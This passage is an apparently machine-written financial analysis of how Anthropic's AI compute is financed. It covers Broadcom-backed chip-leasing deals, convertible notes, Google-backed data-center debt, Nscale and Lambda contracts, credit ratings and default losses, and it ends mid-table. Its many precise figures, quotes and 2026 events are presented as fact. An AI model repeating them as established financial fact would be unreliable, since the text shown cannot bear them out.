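Several of the sums in these deals are close to $42 billion, which makes them easy to confuse:

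| Amount | What it is | Who would owe the money |
|---|---|---|
| $42 billion | The limit on convertible notes for rent | Anthropic, to Broadcom |
| About $42 billion | Senior debt in the plan from early October | The leasing company, to its senior lenders |
| About $43.5 billion | Senior debt in the final deal, according to Reuters | The leasing company, to its senior lenders |
| About $43 billion | Broadcom's maximum liability in the final deal | Broadcom, after a default |

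Adding the senior debt to Broadcom's maximum liability would count the same risk twice, because Broadcom would be covering that debt. The notes are a separate risk. If Anthropic issued all of them and then defaulted, Broadcom could lose up to $42 billion on the notes, in addition to its payments to the senior lenders.

### Why Broadcom accepts the risk

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explains the deal much as Goldberg explains the notes. He told Shao that Broadcom and AMD have had to match Nvidia's support for its customers to stay competitive. In August, Nvidia announced partnerships with six financial firms, including Blackstone, to raise more than $500 billion for AI construction and help customers pay for its chips, according to 杨 in *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底*. An AI company that can't pay upfront will consider financing as well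 as chips, so a supplier with good chips but no financing could lose the order.

Broadcom's executives describe the support as an investment in the company's customers. Amie Thuener, the chief financial officer, said on the September earnings call that Broadcom was helping two leading AI labs "bridge the gap" between their current cash flow and upfront costs. Tan said on the same call that "it makes economic sense for Broadcom to invest in and enable these guys", SiliconANGLE reports.

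A rough calculation suggests he could be right about the October deal. Suppose Broadcom sells $60 billion of equipment that costs it $30 billion to supply. It would make $30 billion before overheads and taxes. If Anthropic defaulted as soon as all the equipment was running, and the equipment then sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23 billion and still be $7 billion ahead. It would lose money only if the equipment sold for less than $13 billion. A later default would usually cost Broadcom less, because Anthropic would have repaid part of the balance.

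The calculation leaves out Broadcom's other losses. A default would probably also trigger Broadcom's promise on the June deal, and Broadcom would lose its largest expected source of new sales while making those payments. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic couldn't have bought the chips without help. That was reasonable in October but is less certain after the November share sales, although Anthropic has many other bills to pay with that money.

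### How much of Broadcom's growth depends on Anthropic

Broadcom forecasts $345 billion of AI revenue over its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years. The October deal could provide up to 18% of that if Broadcom delivers everything by the end of 2028. Anthropic's total share of the revenue will be larger, because the deal covers only a small part of the capacity that Broadcom expects Anthropic to install in those years.

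Mizuho's spring estimate of $42 billion for Broadcom's 2027 revenue from Anthropic may be too low. At the June deal's price, the 5 gigawatts planned for that year would cost $175 billion, more than the $115 billion of AI revenue that Broadcom expects from all its customers in fiscal 2027. Broadcom must expect to record part of the sales a year later or to receive much less for some of this capacity, perhaps because Google buys the chips without complete racks. But even at $12 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic's 5 gigawatts would bring Broadcom $60 billion, more than half of its AI revenue forecast.

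This dependence makes it harder for Broadcom to refuse further support. If Anthropic couldn't finance its orders, Broadcom would need other buyers for the inventory it has already promised to buy. Its potential losses from a failed deal grow as it builds more for Anthropic, which may be why Tan negotiated with the banks himself.

### How investors reacted

Broadcom's shares rose 2.33% on the day of the announcement, according to 杨. The next day they rose about 4%, while the Nasdaq index rose 1.2%, according to AiSeek's *Broadcom Arranges $63 Billion Financing for Anthropic Chip Access* (2026). Investors evidently thought the extra sales were worth more than the added risk, though they were also reacting to other news.

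Anthropic's IPO filing became public on the same day as the deal, and Luria upgraded Broadcom to "buy" the next day. He expected OpenAI to go public too and raise more than Anthropic, according to MarketWatch's *How Broadcom's stock can surge and overcome 'the biggest dislocation'* (2026). Successful listings would give Broadcom's two big AI customers more money to spend on chips.

Kerwin (2026), in *Broadcom*, an analysis for the research firm Morningstar, found that the deal supported its already high forecast and called the shares significantly undervalued. Sirois (2026), in *Broadcom's $63B Anthropic Deal Could Be The One That Finally Gets it*, was more cautious, arguing that the deal gives Broadcom a funded customer but that investors still want to see whether Broadcom can deliver before they pay more for the shares. The stock had fallen almost 5% in 2026 before the announcement.

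Broadcom's shareholders gain from such a deal if Anthropic grows and keeps buying chips, but its lenders get the same interest either way, so they mostly see a larger possible loss. Bank of America's analysts lowered their recommendation on Broadcom's debt, and two months later its bankers helped arrange the largest chip deal.

### The charge of circular financing

董 reports that critics call this kind of arrangement circular financing. They worry that Broadcom's sales may look like independent demand when those sales depend partly on the company's own support.

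The timing makes this worse. The leasing company pays for the racks around the time they arrive, so Broadcom can probably report the revenue in 2027 and 2028, but its promise to the lenders lasts until the leases end, in 2032 or later if they run for five years. If Anthropic defaulted in 2030, Broadcom would have to pay the lenders for sales it had reported years earlier.

Broadcom's defenders can answer that very little of its own money is used in circular financing here. The banks and Blackstone provide the loans, and Broadcom pays only after a default. Anthropic pays the rent, and its heavy use of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter is good evidence that it needs the chips, at least for now. The objection is stronger against the convertible notes, because Broadcom itself would be lending Anthropic the money for rent.

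Tan said the deal shows that there is capital to finance the growth of AI compute. The senior debt is weak evidence for this, because those lenders are relying mostly on Broadcom's backing. The junior lenders don't have that backing, so their willingness to lend is a better measure of confidence in Anthropic. Blackstone was willing to lend $9 billion, but reportedly at more than 10% interest, and the organizers still had to raise about $9 billion more.

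## Data centers and smaller suppliers that must borrow first

The racks that the two chip-leasing companies buy need buildings with power and cooling, which other companies borrow money to provide. The developers of five sites had raised their money by August 2026 with Google's help, but several cloud companies have promised Anthropic capacity they can't yet pay for.

### Five data centers rented to Fluidstack

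Fluidstack, which runs the data centers for the June racks, is renting five sites for Anthropic's use. At each one, the developer's project company, an SPV for that data center alone, borrows the construction money and owns the building. Fluidstack rents the finished building, Anthropic pays Fluidstack, and the project company repays its lenders out of Fluidstack's rent. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the lenders' losses. Epoch AI counted about $15.2 billion of debt across the five sites:

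| Site | Developer | Capacity | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
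| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 million |

The average of $10.6 million per megawatt is less than a third of what the June deal raised per megawatt of chips. River Bend and Meridian Arc carry much more debt for their size than the other three. Their buildings may cost more, or their lenders may be funding a larger share of the cost.

Using several developers saves time because each already controls a site with a power connection, and such sites are scarce. But Fluidstack, which sits between Anthropic and the developers, could fail even while Anthropic was paying on time, leaving the developers without their tenant. Google's support covers that case too.

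### Lake Mariner

Fluidstack signed three ten-year leases at Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's campus in western New York. The leases are worth about $6.7 billion in rent, according to *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025), a notice from Fluidstack's law firm, Cooley. The total rises to about $16 billion if Fluidstack uses its options to extend the leases.

TeraWulf's project companies borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%, or $248 million of interest a year. The rent, which averages $670 million a year, comfortably covers the interest. But the notes are due in 2030, according to TheEnergyMag's *TeraWulf Plans Record $3.2B Notes Offering to Fund AI Data Center Expansion* (2025), and four full years of rent would total only $2.7 billion before interest and running costs. TeraWulf will probably have to borrow again to repay part of the debt.

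Google guarantees $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's rent, which equals the debt but is less than half of the rent due over ten years. After a default, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or it can end the lease with a one-time payment that goes toward the debt. Taking over the lease would make sense if Google wanted the building for its own TPUs, but it would probably rather end the lease if it already had more space than it needed.

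In return, Google received warrants, which are rights to buy TeraWulf shares at a set price. Its first promise at the site covered $1.8 billion of rent and came with warrants on about 41 million shares, according to TeraWulf's lawyers, Paul, Weiss. If the shares rose $10 above the set price, those warrants would be worth at least $410 million to Google, which had put up no cash for construction.

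Google's support for each building starts only when Fluidstack's lease on that building begins, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish construction. In July, Epoch AI expected the last building to reach full capacity around the end of March 2027, about three months later than TeraWulf had planned. During such a delay, TeraWulf owes interest on the building but collects no rent for it.

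These gaps help explain why the rating agencies Moody's and Fitch rated the notes two steps below investment grade despite Google's backing. Investors still placed more than $10 billion of orders, according to Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). The interest rate on TeraWulf's notes was 2 percentage points higher than the 5.75% on the Broadcom-backed A2 notes, but TeraWulf borrowed eight months earlier, and market rates may have changed in between.

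### Two sites without Fluidstack

Google has also agreed to support a much larger project in Hubbard, Texas, where Nexus Data Centers plans a 1.6-gigawatt campus with its own gas power plant. *Anthropic Can't Self-Fund Infrastructure Despite a $965 Billion Valuation* (Park, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google would guarantee billions of dollars of lease and power payments and expected to receive 20% of the project. Three weeks later, *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (Dina, 2026) put the financing package at $16 billion, with Google backing the senior debt. Google's risk in Texas depends directly on Anthropic, because Google would have to step in if Anthropic itself defaulted.

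TeraWulf is leasing a Kentucky campus directly to Anthropic for 20 years, for an estimated $19 billion. According to Oladimeji (2026), in *TeraWulf Seeks $3.5 Billion to Build Data Center for Anthropic*, the company was seeking about $3.5 billion of debt in July, probably including high-yield bonds (those rated below investment grade). Oladimeji mentions Google's backing only for the New York site. If Google isn't backing the Kentucky campus, lenders will have to judge whether Anthropic can pay rent into the late 2040s.

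### Nscale still needs at least $30 billion

In August 2026 Anthropic signed six-year contracts with three smaller cloud companies, Volta, Nscale and Lambda. Volta's is worth $10 billion, according to W.Media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 45 billion AI compute deal with Nscale* (2026). The other two contracts are several times larger.

Nscale, a London company, promised Anthropic about 460 megawatts at its West Virginia campus for up to $44.6 billion. Anthropic pays as Nscale delivers, and under one of the four agreements, Anthropic owes nothing for a block of capacity until it has accepted that block. When Nscale filed for an IPO in September, it had no binding commitments for the financing it expected to need, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026).

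The contract requires Nscale to make "best efforts" to find the money, which means Nscale could meet this duty by trying hard, even if it fails to raise the money. Anthropic can withdraw if the financing for the first building isn't in place by a set deadline, as Dina reports in *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’* (2026).

By mid-November Nscale still needed at least $30 billion for the campus, nearly 100 times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Dina (2026) reports in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* that the company's debt jumped from $137 million in June to $5.5 billion in September, and that it lost $1.69 billion in nine months. Microsoft cancelled one of its British projects in October, and Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, saw this loss as a threat to the listing.

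Reports emerged in early December that Nscale had postponed its IPO until 2027, most likely March. Eastmoney's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) attributes the delay to unsteady investor confidence and obstacles at sites in Britain and Norway. The delay could also hold up borrowing, because lenders usually want shareholders' money in a project to absorb the first losses.

Even so, in October the two companies were discussing another deal, worth about $45 billion, for a second building of the same size. Anthropic may be confident that Nscale will find the money. Anthropic also risks little cash by signing, since it pays only for capacity that Nscale delivers.

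### Lambda's lease and Nvidia's support

Lambda is to supply roughly 350 megawatts at a site Hut 8 is developing in Nueces County, Texas. Anthropic's commitment to Lambda falls by $34.9 billion if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its facility. Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November still listed that condition, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Nvidia holds the main lease on the Texas data center, so Lambda presumably has to get the space from Nvidia. 董 describes the arrangement in *英伟达当“红娘”，Anthropic与“AI云”Lamda达成350亿美元“算力协议*, relaying the Wall Street Journal. The lease helps because Hut 8's lenders can rely on Nvidia's credit instead of Lambda's or Anthropic's. Nvidia also takes on more risk than Google did at Lake Mariner, where Google pays only after a default. As the tenant, Nvidia would owe rent even if Lambda never moved in.

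Nvidia has become a less dependable source of such help. In July it announced a program to support smaller cloud companies' credit in exchange for a share of their revenue, but by the end of August it had paused some of the deals. In late October it was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of debt for Nscale's building. If Nscale missed its construction payments, Nvidia would temporarily run the site while helping to sell it and find another company to rent it. The companies had not signed the agreement when Dina reported on it.

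Two weeks later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. The Information reported that investors and founders expect Nvidia to make fewer deals, and it named Nscale among the companies that depend on Nvidia's pace of investment. Nvidia had by then committed $2 billion to Nscale's latest convertible financing, so it has some reason to keep supporting the project.

### AMD

AMD is a large, established chip maker, so its contract carries a different risk. Anthropic's commitment of more than $20 billion depends on the two sides settling "certain pricing, financing and other purchase and capacity terms", according to the amended filing. The July agreement covers up to 2 gigawatts of GPUs, starting in the first half of 2027. At the June deal's price per gigawatt, $20 billion would buy less than 0.6 gigawatts, so the commitment probably covers only part of the planned hardware.

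AMD bought Anthropic shares in November, before the companies had settled the hardware terms, and it may still invest up to $2.5 billion under the same agreement. If the remaining terms fell through, Anthropic would keep the money it had already received but could lose the rest of the investment and the GPUs.

### What borrowing costs the suppliers

Anthropic's warning that capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" also applies if its suppliers' financing merely becomes more expensive. A supplier could therefore find lenders and still ask Anthropic for a higher price.

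Nscale's contract shows how little financial room a supplier may have. Suppose Nscale borrowed the whole $30 billion and repaid it in equal annual installments over six years, while Anthropic paid the maximum $44.6 billion evenly, about $7.4 billion a year.

| Interest rate | Nscale's annual loan payment | Left for electricity, staff and profit |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $6.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
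| 10% | $6.9 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 12% | $7.3 billion | $0.1 billion |

Nscale's actual payments should be lower, because shareholders will provide part of the money and the building will still be useful after six years. But a few percentage points of interest could absorb most of its margin.

These lenders care a great deal about who the customer is. Lambda obtained an investment-grade rating on a $926 million loan for servers dedicated to an investment-grade customer, according to Davis Polk's *Lambda $926 million senior secured term loan B facility*. Anthropic doesn't have an investment-grade rating, and equipping 350 megawatts at the June deal's price would cost about $12 billion, so the loan is weak evidence of what Lambda would pay to borrow for Anthropic.

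Shares of CoreWeave and Nebius, two larger companies in the same business, fell 28% and 27% in the month before 20 October as investors grew more worried about debt. Five days later Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. That was an exaggeration, since banks and Blackstone announced the $63 billion chip deal the next day, but those senior lenders had Broadcom's backing. Musk also has an interest in the matter, because SpaceX would benefit if smaller rivals failed.

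### When a contract lapses

If Nscale missed its deadline and Anthropic ended the contract, Anthropic would avoid paying up to $44.6 billion but lose 460 megawatts of capacity. That sum and Lambda's $34.9 billion together make up about 37% of the $213.8 billion that Anthropic classes as conditional or open to termination. Each contract works out to a little over $16 million per megawatt a year.

Whether a lapse helps Anthropic depends on why the supplier couldn't borrow. If lenders refused because demand for AI had weakened, Anthropic would probably be glad not to have to pay for the capacity. If they refused because interest rates had risen or the supplier had managed its projects badly, Anthropic would probably still need the chips. Replacing Nscale's capacity at a 30% higher price would cost an extra $2.2 billion a year.

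The premium could be higher if several suppliers lost access to credit at the same time. Anthropic would then need to replace up to 810 megawatts from Nscale and Lambda while their other customers were also looking for capacity. Companies with chips already running, such as SpaceX, could raise their prices.

Anthropic could try to prevent this by paying a supplier in advance or lending it money, which it can afford after the November share sales. Anthropic would then take on the construction risk it had left to the supplier, and it could lose its money if the project still failed. The Fluidstack sites are much less likely to fall through for lack of money, because investors have already lent the funds. That also means Anthropic can't count on a failure to borrow to release it from those contracts if demand falls.

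## How long Anthropic can draw on investment-grade money

Anthropic has no investment-grade rating, but most of the money for its chips comes from lenders who want investment-grade debt. Broadcom supports about three-quarters of the roughly $98 billion in the two chip-leasing deals, so those lenders rely more on Broadcom's credit than on Anthropic's.

### What Fortune reported

According to the summary line of Shao's article, analysts say Anthropic "won't be able to tap investment-grade funding for long". The line doesn't name the analysts or say how long they expect the money to last. People who comment on the financing in the article include Luria of D.A. Davidson, Giudici of KBRA and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate and finance at Columbia Business School.

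If Luria is right that chip companies back their customers to keep up with Nvidia, they will probably keep doing so as long as they can afford to. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks suppliers with plenty of cash and large businesses outside AI can absorb losses. But he warns that a fall in demand for AI would weaken these suppliers just as lenders asked them to pay.

Fortune's sentence could mean that the rating agencies will not rate Anthropic's own debt investment grade. It could also mean that the suppliers, whose good credit Anthropic now borrows against, will reach the limit of what they can support. The words "for long" fit the second reading better, because Anthropic can't lose a rating it has never had. But the two problems are connected, because Anthropic would need much less help from Broadcom and Google if it had an investment-grade rating of its own.

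### Anthropic's own rating

The only known credit rating of Anthropic is BB+, one step below investment grade, which KBRA assigned in June 2026 for the first chip-leasing deal. Broadcom's backing did not cover that deal's junior lenders, so they needed an assessment of Anthropic's own credit. The rating became public in October, when the Financial Times obtained the documents.

According to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026), Anthropic gave KBRA its revenue, its adjusted operating income and an internal forecast for the second quarter, but not its free cash flow (cash from operations minus spending on property and equipment) or its earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. KBRA estimated both and used a risk score in place of a full financial model. 许's *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (2026) reports that KBRA also did not receive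 the detailed terms of the Broadcom notes, which could add $42 billion of debt.

Some of this is now out of date. Anthropic had forecast second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion but took in nearly $11.6 billion, and it then raised about $117 billion in the November share sales. But its commitments have also grown, so KBRA might not give it a higher rating today.

Moody's, S&P and Fitch matter more than KBRA to most bond investors. None had published a rating of Anthropic by 23 November, and none appears to have by early December.

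*OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reported in September that bankers were pressing for investment-grade ratings for both companies. For months, Blackstone told investors that it expected Anthropic to get one by the end of the year. In late October, after the rating agencies had given some guidance, Blackstone told investors in the $63 billion deal that a rating in the BB range or above was more likely, according to 凤凰网's *黑色星期五”的导火索* (2026). The BB range consists of the three highest junk ratings (BB+, BB and BB-).

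Blackstone's change of mind is good evidence of what the agencies were thinking, because Blackstone was looking for other lenders to share the junior debt and had a strong incentive to present Anthropic's credit as strong.

The Financial Times published this on 30 October, when the Nasdaq 100 index of mostly technology shares fell 3.5%. Kevin Paffrath, who hosts a finance channel on YouTube, said the report made the fall worse. Shares had already dropped sharply after disappointing results from Amazon and Intel, so the report was at most one of several causes.

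On 23 November, after Anthropic's IPO, managers of large bond funds still expected the company to receive a rating in the BB range, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. That rating would shut Anthropic out of most of the $8.6 trillion market for investment-grade corporate bonds. International Business Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026) attributes the expectation to Anthropic's spending commitments and to doubts about whether it can generate enough cash to meet them.

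### Why a company with so much cash might get a junk rating

At the end of September Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and owed Amazon $6.2 billion on convertible notes. Tony Trzcinka, who manages investment-grade portfolios at Impax Asset Management, thinks a balance sheet like that supports an investment-grade rating. 董 (2026), in *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级*, quotes him as saying the rating will depend on how the agencies view Anthropic's payment commitments, its short history and its circular ties with suppliers.

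Only $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the first year, and about half of the total falls due after 2030. Investors disagree about how much of a burden the commitments are, and some have misread them. Craig Manchuck, a fund manager at Osterweis Capital Management, asked how to price a company that had "committed to spending US$ 900 billion over the next two years".

Paffrath made a different mistake. He subtracted Anthropic's expected cash after the IPO from about $800 billion of commitments and got a gap of $569 billion. He then assumed annual profit of $32 billion and concluded that Anthropic would need about 17 years to close the gap. But profit is what remains after Anthropic has paid for its compute, so he counted much of the cost twice.

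A fairer test compares the commitments with what Anthropic has left after paying all its costs except compute. In the third quarter that was about $11.3 billion, excluding non-cash donation charges, which is equivalent to $45 billion a year. The commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, so Anthropic would need about 2.6 times the third-quarter rate to cover them without using its reserves. A company whose revenue grew twelvefold in a year could manage that, but a rating agency has to consider what happens if the growth stops.

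The commitments have also become firmer. According to Radar Digital, about $186.2 billion of the $900.9 billion in the final prospectus is conditional or can be terminated, down from $213.8 billion of a slightly smaller total in the amendment of 2 November. The firm part therefore rose by about $33 billion in under three weeks, to $715 billion, which makes Anthropic's capacity more certain and its spending harder to cut.

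### SpaceX's promise to bond investors

When SpaceX went public earlier in 2026, it said in its prospectus that it was committed to maintaining an investment-grade rating. Moody's, S&P and Fitch all gave it one, and in June it sold $25 billion of bonds. According to 董, Anthropic says almost nothing in its prospectus about a target rating and warns that it may need new funding sooner than it expects.

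Such a promise matters to bond investors because it suggests a company would sell shares or cut spending before letting its rating fall. Anthropic probably could not make that promise without limiting how much compute it buys.

SpaceX was also easier to rate. Paffrath points out that it earns money from rocket launches and from Starlink, its satellite internet service, as well as from AI. But it may depend on AI more than it appears to. If Bloomberg is right that Anthropic is SpaceX's "Customer B", more than a third of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue came from a company that bond investors expect to be rated junk.

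SpaceX's bonds fell in price after the sale, despite the three ratings. That may make investors more cautious if Anthropic sells its own bonds.

### The $15 billion credit line

In September Anthropic arranged a five-year, $15 billion credit line with a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley. It can borrow from the line, repay the money and borrow again. The previous limit was about $3 billion.

The banks have security over some of Anthropic's assets and will release it if at least two of Moody's, S&P and Fitch rate Anthropic investment grade. Certain guarantees and restrictions would also end, subject to conditions. KBRA's ratings don't count towards the two, so a one-step upgrade from KBRA would not be enough.

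A better rating would also lower Anthropic's interest rate. Anthropic pays a benchmark rate plus a margin, which is 1.25 percentage points at BBB- and 0.75 points at A. If Anthropic borrowed the full $15 billion, the margin would cost $187.5 million a year at BBB- and $112.5 million at A, a saving of $75 million.

That is a small amount for Anthropic, which took in $75 million of revenue about every ten hours in the third quarter. It also still had $14.8 billion available on the line at the end of September, so in practice it would have saved almost nothing.

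Releasing the collateral is probably worth more than the saving on the credit line. Investors in ordinary bonds have no claim on particular assets, so they are less willing to lend when banks have first claim on those assets. If the banks gave up their claim, Anthropic could sell ordinary bonds more easily. On $100 billion of bonds, an interest rate 3 percentage points lower would save $3 billion a year, 40 times the saving on the credit line.

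### What Anthropic pays without a supplier's backing

Anthropic has not sold ordinary bonds, so its borrowing cost has to be estimated from other deals in which the lender depends mainly on Anthropic:

| Agreed in 2026 | Type of debt | Lender | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Convertible notes for rent | Broadcom | 9% |
| June | Junior debt of the first chip-leasing company | Not public | 8.5% |
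| October | Junior debt of the second chip-leasing company | Blackstone and others | Reportedly more than 10% |

If the rate relayed by 24/7 Wall St. is right, junior lenders charged at least 1.5 percentage points more in October than in June, although KBRA's rating was BB+ both times.

These rates may be higher than Anthropic would pay on ordinary bonds today. The junior lenders in the October deal rank behind the senior lenders and agreed to their terms before the IPO. Lenders to Anthropic itself would have a claim on a company that now holds far more cash.

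### How much credit the suppliers have left

The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) explains in a briefing on data-center bonds that the quality of the tenant and the guarantee limits how high a bond can be rated. Some recent bonds have the same rating as the tenant. Others are investment grade but rated somewhat lower because of risks in the deal's structure, and some are junk because a large technology company's support is missing or starts late.

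TeraWulf's bonds for Lake Mariner fit the last description, because Google's support for each building starts only with the lease. Anthropic therefore needs suppliers with strong credit who will risk it early enough to reassure lenders, but the main candidates are spending heavily themselves.

**Amazon.** Amazon's free cash flow over the twelve months to September was minus $42.4 billion, down from plus $14.8 billion a year earlier. Its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, mainly for AI, and it expects to spend $220 billion this year (Yildirim, 2026, *Amazon's $42.4 Billion Cash Burn Delivers Final Blow In a Rough Week*). These figures imply that its operations brought in about $38 billion more cash than the year before, so its business wasn't getting weaker. Amazon could return to positive free cash flow by building less, but then it would have less capacity to offer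 customers such as Anthropic.

Google also spends more cash on its AI expansion than its operations bring in, Shao reports. That doesn't prevent it from guaranteeing more data centers, because it pays only if a tenant defaults. But lenders will value its guarantees less if it takes on too much debt, and it may still have to buy up to $20 billion of Anthropic's notes.

**Broadcom** still generates plenty of cash, but it has promised the most, and its maximum payments on the two chip deals exceed its total debt in May. Its A- rating is four steps above junk, so the debt it supports is unlikely to lose investment-grade status suddenly. Broadcom would probably stop offering support well before its rating fell to junk, to protect its own borrowing costs.

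AMD raised $4.75 billion in August in its largest ever sale of dollar bonds, weeks after it had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale*). AMD may have wanted the money for other purposes too.

Other strong borrowers are also under pressure. Only one of the four largest cloud and data-center companies reported positive free cash flow in the autumn, according to Yildirim. Fortune reported on 2 November that S&P has put a negative outlook on Meta's rating, which means S&P may lower it. Meta doesn't supply Anthropic, but it competes for the same investors when it borrows.

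Broadcom expects Anthropic to install 16 gigawatts of its chips from 2026 to 2028. At the June deal's price of $35 billion per gigawatt, the two financings cover about 2.8 gigawatts, and the remaining 13 or so would cost roughly $460 billion. If Broadcom backed 70% of the funding, as it did in October, it would have to support about another $320 billion. Its operations would take almost eight years to generate that much cash at the pace of its spring quarter.

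The real figure should be lower because Google may buy some of the chips itself, and Anthropic can pay for others with its own cash or with notes to Broadcom. Broadcom's cash flow should also grow with its sales, and the amount it has promised to cover on each deal will shrink as Anthropic pays rent. Even so, Broadcom can't easily repeat the October deal five or six times in two years. If Anthropic keeps to its plan and doesn't get a better rating, it could run short of supported debt in late 2027 or 2028.

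### Is money already limiting compute?

Epoch AI concluded in August that money was not the immediate limit, based mainly on nearly $50 billion of debt for chips and data centers. Investors arranged much of this debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so they were lending against expected growth. Epoch AI expected later deals to be larger and cheaper.

Two months later, *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described growing "fear and exasperation" among the lenders who fund AI. The banks' hesitation over the $63 billion deal fits this description. Wallstreetcn reported in October that SpaceX, Broadcom and Oracle were selling large amounts of debt and crowding the US bond market.

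The deals completed since August support Epoch AI's view of how much money is available. The October deal was larger than the one in June, and the share sales followed in November. By the end of that month, Anthropic had more cash than it could spend on its commitments in the next two years. There is no sign that it has cancelled a chip order for lack of money.

But the October deal doesn't seem to have been cheaper, since the banks and, reportedly, the junior lenders got higher rates. Epoch AI could still be right in the longer run, because Anthropic had been paying rent on the June racks for only a few months and lenders had little new evidence.

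Hoffman's warning applies more clearly to smaller suppliers such as Nscale. Nscale has a contract with Anthropic, as the chip-leasing companies do, but no large supplier has yet guaranteed its debt. Lack of funding already seems to limit compute for companies without a strong backer, which affects Anthropic when it relies on them for capacity.

The banks plan to sell about $21 billion of the October deal's bonds in early 2027. If investors buy them at full price, Broadcom will find it easier to arrange another deal. If the banks have to sell at a loss, they will probably want to lend less next time, whatever Anthropic's revenue is by then.

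### If the cheap debt runs out

Anthropic could turn to private-credit funds such as Blackstone's, which lend to companies with junk ratings at higher interest rates. The table shows how the higher interest would affect the rent on a deal the size of October's. It assumes that the rent repays $63 billion in equal monthly installments over five years, and leaves out fees and the resale value of the racks.

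| Average interest rate | Rent per year | Total rent |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6% (the earlier estimate for October) | $15.2 billion | $76 billion |
| 10% | $16.1 billion | $80 billion |
| 12% | $16.8 billion | $84 billion |
| 15% | $18.0 billion | $90 billion |

Even at 12%, the rent would be only about 11% higher, because most of it pays for the chips. Anthropic could afford the increase if the chips earn good money. Finding enough lenders might be harder. The organizers had to look for partners to lend about $19 billion of junior debt in October, and without Broadcom they would have needed more than three times as much.

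Anthropic could also sell more shares. At $83 each, raising $100 billion would take about 1.2 billion shares and cut existing shareholders' stakes by about 8%. At half that price, it would take 2.4 billion shares and cut their stakes by about 15%. Anthropic would be most likely to need the money after a fall in demand for AI, when its share price would probably be low. The shares fell 8.5% on 20 November, the day after trading began.

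For a while, Anthropic could spend its own cash instead. For example, it could use cash in place of the junior debt in a future deal, which would avoid paying 10% interest while its reserves earn much less. But it has already committed to spending more through 2030 than it holds, so for each dollar it spends on new chips, it will later have to earn or raise another to pay for existing contracts.

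Anthropic's remaining choice is to use less compute. At the June price, it would get about one gigawatt less of chips for every $35 billion it failed to raise. It can freely cut only the capacity it hasn't yet ordered and, to some extent, the capacity covered by the $186.2 billion of conditional contracts. It would still owe the other roughly $715 billion as suppliers delivered the capacity, even if it could no longer borrow cheaply.

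## Who loses money if Anthropic stops paying

If Anthropic could neither earn nor borrow enough to pay its bills, it would default, and each arrangement would spread the losses differently. Its shareholders would lose the most, because their shares were worth $1.11 trillion at the $83 offering price, more than four times all the financing in this table.

| Arrangement | Who puts up the money | What secures it | Who pays first after a default | What Anthropic's shareholders lose |
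|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit line, $15 billion | Banks | Some of Anthropic's assets | The banks, if the assets fall short | The pledged assets |
| Notes, $6.2 billion issued and up to $35 billion more | Amazon and Google | A claim on Anthropic | Amazon and Google | Whatever goes to repay the notes |
| Notes for rent, up to $42 billion | Broadcom | A claim on Anthropic and the restricted cash | Broadcom | The same, plus the restricted cash |
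| June chip deal, $35.3 billion | Banks, insurers, funds and Atlas | Racks, rent and Broadcom's support | Atlas, then junior lenders, then Broadcom | The use of the racks, and whatever goes to settle unpaid rent |
| October chip deal, $63 billion | Banks, Blackstone and others | Racks, rent and Broadcom's support | Junior lenders, then Broadcom | The same |
| Five data centers, $15.2 billion | Bond investors and other lenders | Buildings, rent and Google's support | Google, up to a limit | The use of the buildings, and whatever goes to settle unpaid rent |
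| Nscale's campus, at least $30 billion | Nobody yet | The campus and Anthropic's payments | Nscale's owners, then its lenders | Capacity that Nscale has not delivered |

### One default, step by step

Suppose Anthropic stops paying at the end of 2028. By then it has paid Broadcom $20 billion of rent in notes, and interest has raised that debt to about $22 billion. The October racks all arrived a year earlier and sell for half their original cost, while the June racks are older and sell for a third of theirs.

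Shareholders, who rank last for repayment, would lose money first because the share price would fall long before Anthropic missed a payment. Anthropic had about $250 billion after the November share sales, and it would probably have to use up most of that and its credit line before it missed one.

If the rent stopped, the two chip-leasing companies could sell their racks. The June racks would sell for about $12 billion and the October racks for about $30 billion. The senior lenders would still be owed about $20 billion on the June deal and about $36 billion on the October deal.

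| Who loses | Amount |
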